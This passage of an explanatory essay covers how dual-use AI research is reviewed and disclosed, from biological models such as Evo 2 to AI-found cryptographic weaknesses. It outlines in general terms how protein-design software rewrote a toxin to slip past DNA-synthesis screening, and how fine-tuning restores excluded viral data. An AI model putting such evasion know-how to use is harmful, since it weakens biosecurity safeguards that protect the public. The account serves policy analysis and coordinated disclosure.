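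The Partnership expected researchers reporting major advances to write more than those reporting small ones, who could cite an earlier discussion and consider only what their own paper added. This avoids hundreds of identical paragraphs about deepfakes. But the Partnership recognised that it also gives researchers a reason to understate their contribution. It also encourages the excuse, which Liu and colleagues later found, that the whole subfield shares the problem. The Partnership noted that a small improvement can push a harmful technology past a tipping point, and left such cases to the separate risk review.

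It also warned that a good discussion of misuse could serve as a "roadmap" for attackers. Authors could avoid this by giving reviewers the full discussion and cutting parts of it from the published paper.

The Partnership's other suggestions for the field included a database of expert reviewers, risk levels like those for biology laboratories, and possibly an advisory body modelled on the American biosecurity board. However, the Partnership doubted that the board had worked well, given its reversal over bird flu, and pointed out that one country's board could not handle a global field.

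### The "criminality from faces" paper

Without a clear process, objections tend to reach publishers as public protest. In May 2020 a university press release announced that Springer would soon publish a paper claiming to predict criminality from photographs of faces. The next month, a large group of AI researchers and other experts wrote an open letter asking Springer to withdraw the offer of publication and to condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality. They also asked all publishers to refuse similar studies.

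The Montreal institute presented the case as researchers pressing Springer to withdraw a paper, and as evidence that journals still publish problematic research. But according to the Partnership on AI, Springer said the paper had been considered for a conference and its proceedings and ultimately rejected. If so, ordinary review may have worked, and the protesters were responding to a premature press release. Outsiders cannot tell how much the letter influenced the decision to reject the paper.

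The case is also an imperfect guide to dual-use research. The critics objected to the paper's intended use and the science behind it, not to what a criminal might do with an accurate result. Public pressure suits such a case because publicity exposes bad science, but an open letter about a working method for making a toxin would tell thousands of people that the method existed.

### Reviewing too late

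Researchers submit a paper to a conference after they have collected the data, trained the model and written up the results. Ethics reviewers see it later still, because technical reviewers must first read and flag it. In 2026 the main period for ethics reviews at NeurIPS was 6 to 20 July, with emergency reviews until 13 August.

By then the paper may have been online for months. NeurIPS does not penalise authors for posting preprints, and wants them to share their work promptly and establish when they did it. If an ethics reviewer then asks the authors to remove a dangerous detail, they can cut it from the conference version, but not from copies that people have already downloaded. Redaction and staged release, which the Partnership recommended for risky papers, work only if the authors have not already published everything. In 1940 Gregory Breit could keep a fission paper secret by asking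 an editor to hold it, but a conference cannot keep a paper secret by rejecting it after it has been posted as a preprint, and only denies its authors some prestige.

Late review also limits what authors can fix. In 2021, NeurIPS rejected one main-track paper on ethical grounds. The organisers thought its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes before the final deadline. If someone had raised the problem when the project began, a different dataset or experiment might have been enough to fix it.

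Both groups therefore wanted researchers to think about harm earlier. The Partnership argued that conferences would rarely need to withhold papers if research leaders dealt with the risks first, and American life-science rules now similarly require review of some experiments before they are funded. But early reviewers have less information. They can recognise a plan to clone voices, but not an ability that a general-purpose model acquires unexpectedly during training. A laboratory training such a model would need to review the project at the start and again before anyone posts the paper.

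Conferences could at least start screening papers earlier. NeurIPS collects abstracts before the full papers, so its organisers could run their keyword search on the abstracts as they arrive and ask researchers who submit sensitive work to delay their preprints until an ethics reviewer has read the paper. That would not help with papers already online, and researchers worried that others will publish the same result first might refuse.

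## AI models for biology, 2023–2026: withheld data and restricted access

Conferences review papers only after the work is finished, but developers of AI models for biology can act earlier because they choose the training data and who may use the model. Since 2023, researchers have tried or proposed three ways to limit misuse while still publishing: leaving dangerous data out of training, giving sensitive material only to people a third party has vetted, and grading biological data by risk so that every developer follows the same rules.

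### What the models do

DNA is a string of four chemical letters, and a protein is a string of 20 kinds of building block. A model trained on these strings works much like the language model behind a chatbot, but it learns to predict, for example, the next letter of DNA instead of the next word. Brian Hie of Stanford University helped lead the development of the genome model Evo 2. In Progress Educational Trust's *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI*, he compares evolution's imprint on genetic sequences to the world's imprint on internet text.

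The model needs no labels describing what each gene does. Harmful mutations tend to die out, so they are rare in the training data and the model assigns them a low probability. A geneticist can use that probability to judge whether a patient's mutation is likely to cause disease. The model can also generate new sequences, and related models design proteins for medicines and vaccines.

The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, built Evo 2 with the chipmaker Nvidia and several universities. They trained it on 9 trillion letters of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). The letters came from more than 100,000 species. Training took several months on over 2,000 Nvidia processors, according to the institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*.

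Few university laboratories could pay to train a model like Evo 2, which is one reason to publish its weights. Arc Institute released the model in February 2025 and describes it as the largest fully open biological model of its time, meaning that outsiders could get the training data and code as well as the weights. Developers of such models also have less to protect than OpenAI does. Work on whole genomes has come largely from nonprofit and academic groups, according to CAS, the American Chemical Society's information service. These groups gain reputation when other people use what they built.

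### Leaving data out

The Evo 2 team removed viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data. It kept phages, which infect only bacteria.

The exclusion left Evo 2 poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses, so it offers little to people who study influenza or design vaccines against it. It is probably also less useful for gene therapy, which often delivers genes inside shells taken from viruses that infect people. Later tests showed that further training can restore some of the missing ability. Because anyone can download the model and train it further, the exclusion makes misuse harder but does not permanently prevent it.

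Withholding training data may still be worthwhile as an obstacle to misuse. Nobody has to apply for permission to use the model, and anyone who uses it as released gets the safer version. But the team cannot strengthen the obstacle in copies that people have already downloaded.

### The AI-designed viruses of 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Hie, his student Samuel King and their colleagues posted a preprint about AI-designed viruses. *Science* published the work on 6 August 2026, and some news reports treated it as a new breakthrough. Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* makes clear that both rounds of alarm were about the same study.

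The team used its genome models, including Evo 2, to write complete genomes for phages that kill the bacterium *E. coli*. Stanford University's *AI designs a novel E. coli killer* (2026) reports that the researchers made and tested nearly 300 of them, and Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* confirms that 16, or about 5%, infected their target. Some of the 16 did as well as their natural relatives. Mixtures of them overcame two strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to the natural virus, which matters because bacteria keep evolving resistance to antibiotics.

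The researchers published their results and general approach, and anyone can download Evo 2. They showed restraint mainly in earlier choices, working on a virus that harms only bacteria and using a model that had not been trained on viruses of plants or animals. The designs were also more than 90% similar to existing phages. The result was much less alarming than the phrase "AI-designed virus" suggests, but it showed publicly that a model could write a whole working genome.

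Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University wrote a commentary for *Science* to accompany the phage paper. CIDRAP's *AI-created bacteriophage overcame resistant bacterial strains, but experts emphasize need for safeguards* reports their argument that nobody should use these methods to generate viruses that infect humans, animals or plants, and that developers should keep sensitive viral sequences out of training data. The Evo 2 team had already voluntarily excluded such sequences, and the phage paper itself called for better biosecurity. The two sides therefore disagreed more about whether to rely on laboratories to take precautions than about what those precautions should be.

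The commentary also came late, because the preprint had been public for almost 11 months when the journal's experts published their warning. If *Science* had asked for cuts, it would have faced the same problem as a conference whose authors have already posted their paper.

Hie defends open release, arguing that it speeds up research and that existing pathogens are more dangerous than AI designs because they are easier to obtain and produce. According to Stanford University, he also argues that developers can build safety checks into AI, whereas evolution has none. The comparison with existing pathogens is a sound argument about marginal risk in 2026. Guerra (2026), who is much more worried than Hie, agrees in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that models cannot yet design viruses that infect people, and notes that the phage work took elite scientists with excellent equipment. But the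 weights will still be in circulation when other tools have improved. The argument about safety checks is weaker, because the main check in Evo 2 is the data left out of its training, and users can alter the model.

### The Paraphrase Project

Dangerous results in this field include new uses of existing software as well as models. In October 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing a case study for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available protein-design software could rewrite a known toxin so that companies that make DNA to order would no longer recognise it.

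DNA synthesis companies matter because a design on a computer is harmless until somebody makes it. They verify their customers' identities and use software to check each order for dangerous sequences. More than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries belong to a consortium that develops common standards for these checks.

Horvitz and Wittmann asked two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, to test thousands of rewritten versions of ricin, a plant toxin. Nearly all passed screening. Jacob Beal, whose team at the defence contractor RTX BBN makes screening software, tried 10,000 versions and caught almost none, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). When Horvitz brought a paper on the findings to the workshop, a White House official told him, "You probably don't want to distribute this."

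The team borrowed coordinated disclosure from computer security and told the wider industry only once there was a fix to offer.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Microsoft finds the gap, and the main screening tools get a first fix within about two weeks |
| July 2024 | The team tells the consortium's members about the gap and the improved software |
| December 2024 | A preprint appears with many details left out |
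| October 2025 | *Science* publishes a fuller paper, and researchers can apply for the rest |

When deciding whom to tell, Beal saw no purpose in excluding anyone who had the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours, as Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains. This rule applies Shevlane and Dafoe's concept of counterfactual possession to defenders.

### How well the fix worked

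After the first repair, the team generated about 76,000 variants of 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses, to check whether the repair worked for more than ricin. Some of the original tools caught a fair share of the variants and others hardly any, so there is no single "before" figure for the whole industry. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues reported in their December 2024 preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, that after the repairs the tools caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work.

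The improvement was large, but the 97% covers only the variants that software scored as likely to keep their function, and, as an average, it could hide one weak tool. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* points out that nobody made any of the proteins, so it is unclear whether they would have been toxic. The 2021 drug-discovery experiment left the same question open. The tests also used design software from 2023. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist, would like the study to be repeated every six months.

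The conditions favoured disclosure. A fix was possible, and it had to reach a few dozen companies instead of millions of computer users. There was also little sign of an imminent attack. Diggans told Science News that "close to zero" people have tried to order harmful proteins.

In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said the fix took a week or two and the first paper took a month. The team then spent one and a half to two years working out what to publish and how.

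### A third party to hold the details

Governments, biosecurity organisations and other experts gave the team contradictory advice. Some wanted everything published so that people could build defences, while others wanted the details kept secret indefinitely. The team sent *Science* a version of the paper without the most sensitive parts. According to The Tech, the journal rejected it because it was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work.

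The bird-flu researchers of 2012 had reached a similar impasse and had nowhere to put the details. Horvitz's team arranged for the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, to hold them. The team went through the material and asked of each item whether publishing it would make harm easier than it already was. Most of it went into the paper. What was left fell into three tiers:

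1. the rewritten protein sequences
2. those sequences together with a record of which ones the screening tools had caught
3. the code that produced them

An applicant tells IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of experts reviews the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Tessa Alexanian, a technical lead at IBBIS, told Microsoft Research that the committee looks for reasons to exclude applicants and expects to approve the rest. Rejected applicants get a list of reasons and can reply.

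Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the scheme permanently, modelled on the funding of a Stanford study of AI that will continue for as long as the university exists. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* does not give the sum. The agreement allows IBBIS to release material once the danger has passed, as Gregory Breit promised the physicists in 1940. It also sets out how to hand over the archive if the nonprofit closes. Microsoft believes the scheme is the first use of tiered access for an information hazard that a leading scientific journal has formally endorsed.

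The arrangement kept some material private but also made the public paper more informative. Alexanian said the 2025 paper restored a good deal of information missing from the 2024 preprint. Its appendix even included the original ricin report, which the official had advised Horvitz not to distribute. Editors and authors could argue about individual details because they no longer had to choose between printing each one and withholding it entirely.

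The same approach can apply to a model. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, proposed that developers set stricter conditions for riskier tools. They argued that managed access also lets a developer oversee how people use a tool. Evo 2's developers would have had to give up open weights to gain that oversight.

### Biosecurity data levels

Both approaches so far depend on the conscience of one team. A group of 12 researchers has proposed controlling the data instead, so that a developer who ignores the risk would still lack the ingredients. Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, published the plan in *Science* in February. They come from Fordham, Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Stanford, Columbia and New York University, and include Inglesby and Hanke. (The criticism of the phage study and the main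 proposal for new rules therefore come partly from the same people.)

Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) recall in *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* that the idea grew out of a 2025 meeting for the 50th anniversary of Asilomar. More than 100 researchers had endorsed an earlier, more general appeal. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) mistakenly reported that they had endorsed the framework.

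The plan has five biosecurity data levels, numbered from 0 to 4 and modelled on the biosafety levels that determine which laboratories may handle Ebola. Most biological data would be at level 0 and stay open. Restrictions would tighten with each level, and level 4 would cover the data most likely to give a model dangerous abilities. The authors worry most about measurements that link a virus's genes to how easily it spreads, how ill it makes people, or how well it escapes immunity and treatment. They want governments to treat such data rather like health records, which approved researchers can often analyse without publishing them.

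Restricting data makes sense because biologists do not know the rules that turn a sequence into a living thing. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) predicts that models will keep learning those rules from large datasets. Laboratory measurements are also slow and expensive to produce, whereas code is easy to copy. An administrator could apply many of the data restrictions from a list, as with the 2012 policy on pathogens.

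The plan mainly concerns new data, since nobody can withdraw what is already online. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, a related conference paper, sets out technical restrictions for each level and rules for newly created pathogen data. The levels would do little to stop another developer from adding back the viral sequences that the Evo 2 team left out of its training data, because those sequences are mostly in public databases. They would do more to restrict data from detailed experiments carried out over the next decade.

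Allison Berke of the research institute RAND told Scientific American that nobody knows how training data translate into a model's abilities. A model might need data on a particular virus to design something like it, or it might extrapolate from data on less sensitive viruses. If it can extrapolate, restricting the most sensitive data would hinder researchers a good deal and protect people less than its proponents hope.

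*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic. Laboratories worldwide needed data on the new virus immediately, and the data were both sensitive and urgent because the virus could spread between people. A rule that automatically opens the data during an outbreak would help if someone had the authority to declare an outbreak quickly.

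According to *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), the National Academies prefer a less restrictive alternative, which is to decide in advance which developments should trigger which responses, without blanket limits on hypothetical risks. This would spare researchers restrictions that turn out to be unnecessary. But it depends on somebody noticing the trigger in time, and data published before then would stay public.

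### Gatekeepers, replication and developers who opt out

Any committee that decides who is a legitimate scientist may favour people from institutions it knows. IBBIS tries to limit this by accepting a good explanation from applicants without a recognised affiliation and by giving reasons for rejection. These protections are useful, but a researcher at a small university in Kenya may still find it harder to satisfy reviewers than one at Stanford. IBBIS could check for this bias by publishing how many people apply from each country, how many it accepts and how long they wait.

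Restricting access also takes money. Most university groups cannot pay a nonprofit to guard their data forever, as Microsoft could. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) notes that academics bear the costs of managed access and get little credit for it. They get much more credit for a popular open model. Unless funders pay for managed access, researchers with small budgets will have to choose between publishing everything and publishing very little.

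Restrictions also make results harder to check. The Paraphrase team partly addressed this by giving approved researchers the code and data, which is more than many AI papers offer. But a scientist who finds an error in confidential material may not be allowed to publish the evidence. IBBIS could let a second approved group confirm the error and publish a joint statement. Replication is easier for a model trained without some data because everyone can examine the same weights, though nobody can tell from them how a model trained on all the data would have behaved.

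The most serious objection is that other developers need not comply. "Currently we're running on a lot of goodwill," Toby Webster of the biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio told Scientific American. The Evo 2 team is one of many working in this area, and a 2026 review by CAS found 58 studies of genome models. According to Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, U.S. rules govern who may possess a dangerous pathogen but not who may see its genetic data. The federal ban on dangerous gain-of-function research does not apply to most computational work. While some developers withhold data, the federal government's Genesis Mission aims to train AI on very large collections of scientific data.

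Some measures work better than others when only some developers adopt them. If one team leaves viral data out of its training set and a rival publishes an equally good model trained on everything, the first team has achieved almost nothing. A laboratory that withholds its own new measurements can achieve more, because a rival would have to repeat the experiments. Screening DNA orders depends least on developers, since it applies to a design whichever model produced it.

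Screening DNA orders depends on the cooperation of suppliers, and it is still mostly voluntary. The heads of the leading AI companies endorsed a form of screening in June 2026, and members of Congress have proposed making it compulsory. Guerra supports compulsory screening and limits on sensitive data, but thinks the United States must also work with China, because controls that cover only half the world will fail.

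## Cryptography: voluntary review in 1981 and withheld AI findings in 2026

Microsoft could give the most sensitive details of its toxin study to a neutral nonprofit, but the academics who began publishing serious work on cryptography in the 1970s had no such option. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wanted to review their papers, and it both protects the government's communications and breaks other countries' codes. A paper that helped a bank protect its messages could also make a foreign embassy's messages harder for the NSA to read.

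### A warning letter and two secrecy orders

Until the mid-1970s, governments did most cryptographic research in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a paper showing how two strangers could exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. The next year three researchers at MIT devised RSA, a practical version whose security depends on how hard it is to split a very large number into its prime factors. RSA still protects much of the internet.

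In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, a professional society for engineers, about its conferences and journals. He warned that authors who published work on cryptography might break arms-export rules, which treated technical data on ciphers like data on weapons. Meyer wrote as a private citizen, but reporters discovered that he worked for the NSA. The agency said he had acted on his own.

The government prosecuted nobody, but the letter led MIT to stop mailing copies of the RSA paper while its lawyers studied the rules. At a conference that October, Hellman presented two students' papers himself while they stood beside him, because a tenured professor could better withstand a long court case. In 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that using the export rules to license academic publication would be unconstitutional.

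The government could also silence researchers through patent law. In April 1978 it placed secrecy orders on two patent applications. George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied to patent an encryption device, and a group of inventors in Seattle had applied to patent a voice scrambler. The inventors risked two years in prison if they described their work. They protested publicly, and the government withdrew Davida's order in June and the Seattle group's in October.

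Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, then tried persuasion. In a January 1979 speech, he argued that unrestricted publication could damage national security and asked academics for a dialogue. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up a study group in 1980. Its members included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer.

### The voluntary scheme of 1981

In February 1981 the group recommended an experiment in voluntary review. Authors could send the NSA a manuscript before publication, and the agency would reply promptly and explain any cut or delay it wanted. If an author objected, a five-member committee would examine the dispute. The NSA's director would choose two members and the president's science adviser the other three. The committee could only advise, and the author and the journal would remain free to print the paper unchanged.

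In a minority report, Davida called the NSA's effort to control cryptography "unnecessary, divisive, wasteful, and chilling". He argued that businesses and citizens increasingly needed good ciphers, which improve only when outsiders can study and attack them. He thought the NSA should protect its advantage by staying ahead of other researchers.

Authors submitted papers, but the NSA asked for changes to only a handful. This may mean that the NSA used its influence sparingly, that little of the work was sensitive, or that authors did not submit the most sensitive papers.

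The scheme gradually faded. In 1940 Gregory Breit could reach nearly every important fission paper through a few American editors, but by the mid-1980s cryptographers were holding annual conferences in both Europe and America, and the NSA had no claim to review papers from Israel or Japan. The internet weakened the NSA's position further. In 1989 the agency asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the two students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977. Xerox, a large government contractor, agreed, but a reviewer passed a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it to an online discussion group.

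Inman had meanwhile warned scientists in other fields to accept similar reviews or expect legislation. A National Academy of Sciences panel replied in 1982 that scientific achievement would make the country more secure than secrecy would, which was close to Davida's argument. In September 1985 President Reagan largely adopted this view in a directive, NSDD-189, which leaves federally funded fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the government is supposed to classify the work. It may not restrict publication of unclassified work except as the law provides.

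The directive does not count research as fundamental if a company keeps it to itself. It therefore protects a university cryptographer with a federal grant much better than it protects an AI company with an unpublished discovery.

### How long one secret lasted

While academics were arguing with the NSA about new papers, the agency and IBM were keeping a major discovery secret. In the early 1970s, IBM researchers designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977 found a general method of attacking ciphers of this kind. The method is now called differential cryptanalysis.

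The attacker has the target encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then examines how the two encrypted messages in each pair differ. In a weak cipher, some differences appear more often than they would by chance, and which ones do depends partly on the key. With enough pairs, the attacker can work out the key.

IBM had this method by 1974, and the NSA already knew of it. Together they made sure that the new standard could resist it, but did not explain their design choices because doing so would have revealed the attack. Don Coppersmith, who had worked on the cipher at IBM, explained in 1994 that disclosure would have weakened America's advantage over other countries in cryptography.

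The Israeli researchers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir rediscovered the method and published it in 1990, so the secret had lasted at least 16 years. They found that small changes to DES would have made it much weaker. Their best attack on the full cipher, published later, was impractical because it needed about 2⁴⁷ chosen messages, or roughly a million gigabytes of data.

The secrecy helped American code-breakers and did not endanger users of DES, but it harmed others. The Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, evidently without knowing about the attack, and Biham and Shamir broke it easily. In the United States, critics suspected for years that the NSA had hidden a weakness in DES, because nobody would explain the design of its internal tables. The tables turned out to be stronger than the critics could have known, although the NSA had also favoured a short key, which worried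 them.

Sixteen years is probably close to the most that secrecy could achieve. Britain's code-breaking agency invented the essentials of RSA in 1973 and kept them secret, but the MIT researchers found the same thing four years later.

### July 2026: the attack on HAWK

By the 2020s cryptographers were replacing RSA for a different reason. A large quantum computer, which nobody has yet built, could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the other main system for exchanging keys and signing data online. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published its first "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand such a machine, and continued looking for more.

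HAWK, one of the candidates, is a digital signature scheme, which proves who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. Its designers included Leo Ducas of Leiden University, according to the university's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). On 28 July, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on HAWK.

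HAWK's security depends on a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions. Academics had proved that a certain symmetry in the grid would allow a faster attack, but they did not know whether HAWK's grid had that symmetry. Mythos Preview found that it did, according to QNu Labs, a security company. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the work took about 60 hours.

The attack cut the expected number of operations needed to break the smallest version of HAWK, a test size, from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸. At a billion operations a second, that reduces the time from 585 years to less than five minutes. The two larger versions, intended for real use, remained infeasible to break but lost much of their safety margin. The designers could have restored that margin with bigger keys, but this would have reduced the compactness that made HAWK attractive, and they withdrew the scheme the next day.

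Anthropic had told the designers in June and agreed the timing of the release with them. This was coordinated disclosure under almost ideal conditions, because nobody was using HAWK. The company also published an improved attack on a shortened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for bulk data, but the attack did not affect the full AES that protects real systems.

### November: rumours, a review group and the lattice papers

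On 16 November Anthropic privately sent several cryptographers new results on lattices, which are the basis of NIST's main post-quantum standards. That month, speculation spread online that AI companies had broken important codes. Some people claimed that a model could factor large numbers quickly, which would break RSA. AI had recently solved several famous mathematical problems, so these claims no longer sounded absurd.

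On the last weekend of November, Steve Weis, an engineer at Anthropic, shared the website of a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Its 21 members, among them Dan Boneh of Stanford and Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins, advise on how to disclose a broken cipher, warn those affected and make systems easier to repair. They serve in a personal capacity, according to CircleID's *Cryptographers Form Group to Advise on Disclosure of Cryptographic Breaks*. Weis had to explain that the group was independent of Anthropic and that his post was not a hint. Wheatley (2026), in *Cryptography researchers form new group amid rising speculation*, thought the post had fed the rumours about encryption discoveries anyway. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, noted that at its launch the group had not said how it would choose cases or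 whether it had any formal authority.

*Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts how the secret of the lattice papers leaked. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who knew about the work, posted a digital fingerprint of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. Someone then used two AI models to guess titles until one matched. A fingerprint can safely conceal a long technical description, but a title made of predictable words is easier to guess.

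Anthropic published the papers on 30 November, and the review group released its assessment the same day. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) describes the most prominent result as a quantum attack on some lattices with extra structure, the kind that NIST's standards use. The computation it requires grows "quasi-polynomially" with the size of the system, much more slowly than expected.

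In a simplified example, an older attack takes 2ⁿ steps on a system of size *n*, so doubling the size from 512 to 1,024 multiplies the attacker's work by 2⁵¹². If a quasi-polynomial attack takes *n* to the power of log₂ *n* steps, the same doubling raises the work from 2⁸¹ to 2¹⁰⁰, a factor of about 500,000. Defenders would then need a much larger increase in key size to gain the same added security.

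But this formula leaves out the attack's enormous fixed overhead. At the sizes people use, the attack takes vastly more computing than older attacks that are already impossible to carry out, and it needs a large quantum computer. The review group called the attack's scale "galactic" and advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards, preferably at the highest security level their systems can support. It also wanted NIST to standardise alternatives based on other mathematics, in case someone improves the attack.

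Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, was more troubled by the result. He had long wondered why NIST chose the more structured lattices to save space. He also did not understand why Anthropic withheld the paper after rumours began, since it posed no immediate threat. The two-week embargo gave experts time to prepare a calm assessment. But by its last few days the rumours were more alarming than the paper, and publishing early would have corrected at least some of them.

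### December: a warning without details

Two days later, on 2 December, the NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up the move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It attributed part of the urgency to recent discoveries that AI companies had privately disclosed to the government, according to the notice reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). The discoveries affected some systems in current use and were separate from the lattice papers. The NSA's migration plan already included a 1 January deadline, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

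Eight companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, supported the call that day. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote that he had been briefed but could not give details, and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Yet the NSA and two other government offices also said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the messages left even security experts unsure how serious the problem was.

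Anthropic and OpenAI tried to settle the matter with a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They confirmed that each company, working on its own, had discovered weaknesses in part of the cryptography that secures internet traffic while it was testing models it had not released. The problem lies in the underlying mathematics, and NIST's post-quantum standards are unaffected. The companies named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They have restricted access to the findings and moved the deadline for their own switch to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

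### Why Anthropic published some results and withheld others

The companies have not published a rule for such decisions, but the cases suggest one.

| | HAWK | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use when found | No | Yes | Yes |
| Effect on real systems | None | None at present | No immediate threat, according to the companies |
| Replacement | Other candidates | Not yet needed | NIST's post-quantum standards |
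| Told first | The designers | Several cryptographers | The US government |
| Private period before publication | One to two months | Two weeks | Still private |

Anthropic published the lattice attack even though the lattice standards are in use, so deployment alone does not explain the difference. The difference depends on whether the details could help somebody attack a deployed system before its users can replace it. The lattice attack is so far from practical that cryptographers gain more from studying it than attackers do. The companies presumably think the undisclosed weaknesses are closer to practical use. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

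The undisclosed weaknesses have a good remedy, but it spreads more slowly than a software patch because RSA and elliptic curves are built into websites, bank cards, factory equipment and the chips that check whether an update is genuine. In 2024 NIST proposed allowing both until 2035. IBM and the NSA could quietly protect DES in the 1970s because they changed it before anyone used it. In 2026 millions of organisations have to act, so somebody has to tell them to hurry, and most will have to act without knowing exactly why.

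The benefit of withholding also depends on what the cryptography protects. Suppose an organisation switches at the end of 2028 and an adversary learns to exploit the weakness in 2032. Forging the organisation's old signatures would then be mostly useless, since its systems no longer accept them. But a confidential medical record sent in 2027 is still at risk if the adversary kept a copy of the encrypted message. The NSA warns in its notice that adversaries are already collecting such messages. For such messages, withholding the finding only delays the damage, and switching quickly matters more than keeping the finding secret.

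### Speculation, markets and claims nobody can check

The warnings frightened people. *The 'AI Fear Arbitrage', and Who Profits from the Panic* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the rumour that AI had broken RSA reached local television, and that people online told one another to fill water jugs and print out documents. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies, which use elliptic-curve signatures to prove ownership, fell sharply, while shares in security companies rose. By the end of the week, a US official was assuring reporters that nobody was draining bank accounts.

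It is hard to say how much of this came from withholding the methods. Much of the speculation began before the NSA's notice, and a full description of a real weakness might have alarmed investors more. The piecemeal announcements probably made matters worse. Two days after an unrelated paper on a similar subject appeared, the government issued both an urgent notice and a reassurance. The companies took three more days to explain that the two discoveries were different. They could have explained this alongside the original warning.

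Parekh also summarises an essay by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who argued in the *New York Times* that AI companies profit from such panics. On the morning of 30 November, when the rumours were at their height, Anthropic's chief executive called for more regulation and the company's shares rose. Parekh is less convinced, and the timing is weak evidence, since Anthropic did not start the rumours and later tried to calm them. But an AI company benefits when people believe its AI is powerful, which is one reason to check claims like these.

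Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery is new and valid. His confirmation is useful because the centre has real expertise, but the NSA had briefed the centre, and neither agency has published its reasoning. Outsiders currently cannot judge how urgent the switch is or whether the government waited too long to warn the public. VandeHei reports that private talks had been going on since the summer. Any organisation that bought equipment in the meantime may have to replace it sooner than it planned.

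Cryptography has better ways to verify a secret finding than most fields do. A company that says it can break a system could invite independent experts to publish a test public key, then prove its claim by recovering the matching private key, without revealing its method. If the attack needs too much computing power to run on full-size keys, the company could demonstrate it on smaller ones, although rivals would also learn what to look for. More discreetly, the company could show the details to a few members of the review group, who could publish a verdict on how serious the weakness is, as they did for the lattice papers.

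Adversaries have learned a good deal even from the vague statements. A foreign laboratory now knows that current AI can find a mathematical weakness in some widely used system, and Prince's post suggested where to look. Saying nothing might not have been safer, because adversaries can draw conclusions from silence, as Georgy Flerov did in 1942. It would also have left everyone else without a reason to hurry.

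### Did the government ask for a pause?

On 3 December the *New York Times* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography. According to Faisal (2026), the agency also wanted them to limit any later work to a small team coordinating closely with it. The NSA reportedly made the request weeks earlier, before the rumours. Three days after that report, VandeHei wrote in Axios that the Trump administration had asked the laboratories to pause, and that it was unclear whether all of them did.

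The NSA disputed these reports on 8 December and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). Two major outlets have reported a request, both without naming their sources. It seems likely that officials asked for some kind of restraint, but the terms and each company's response remain unconfirmed.

### Should the research slow down?

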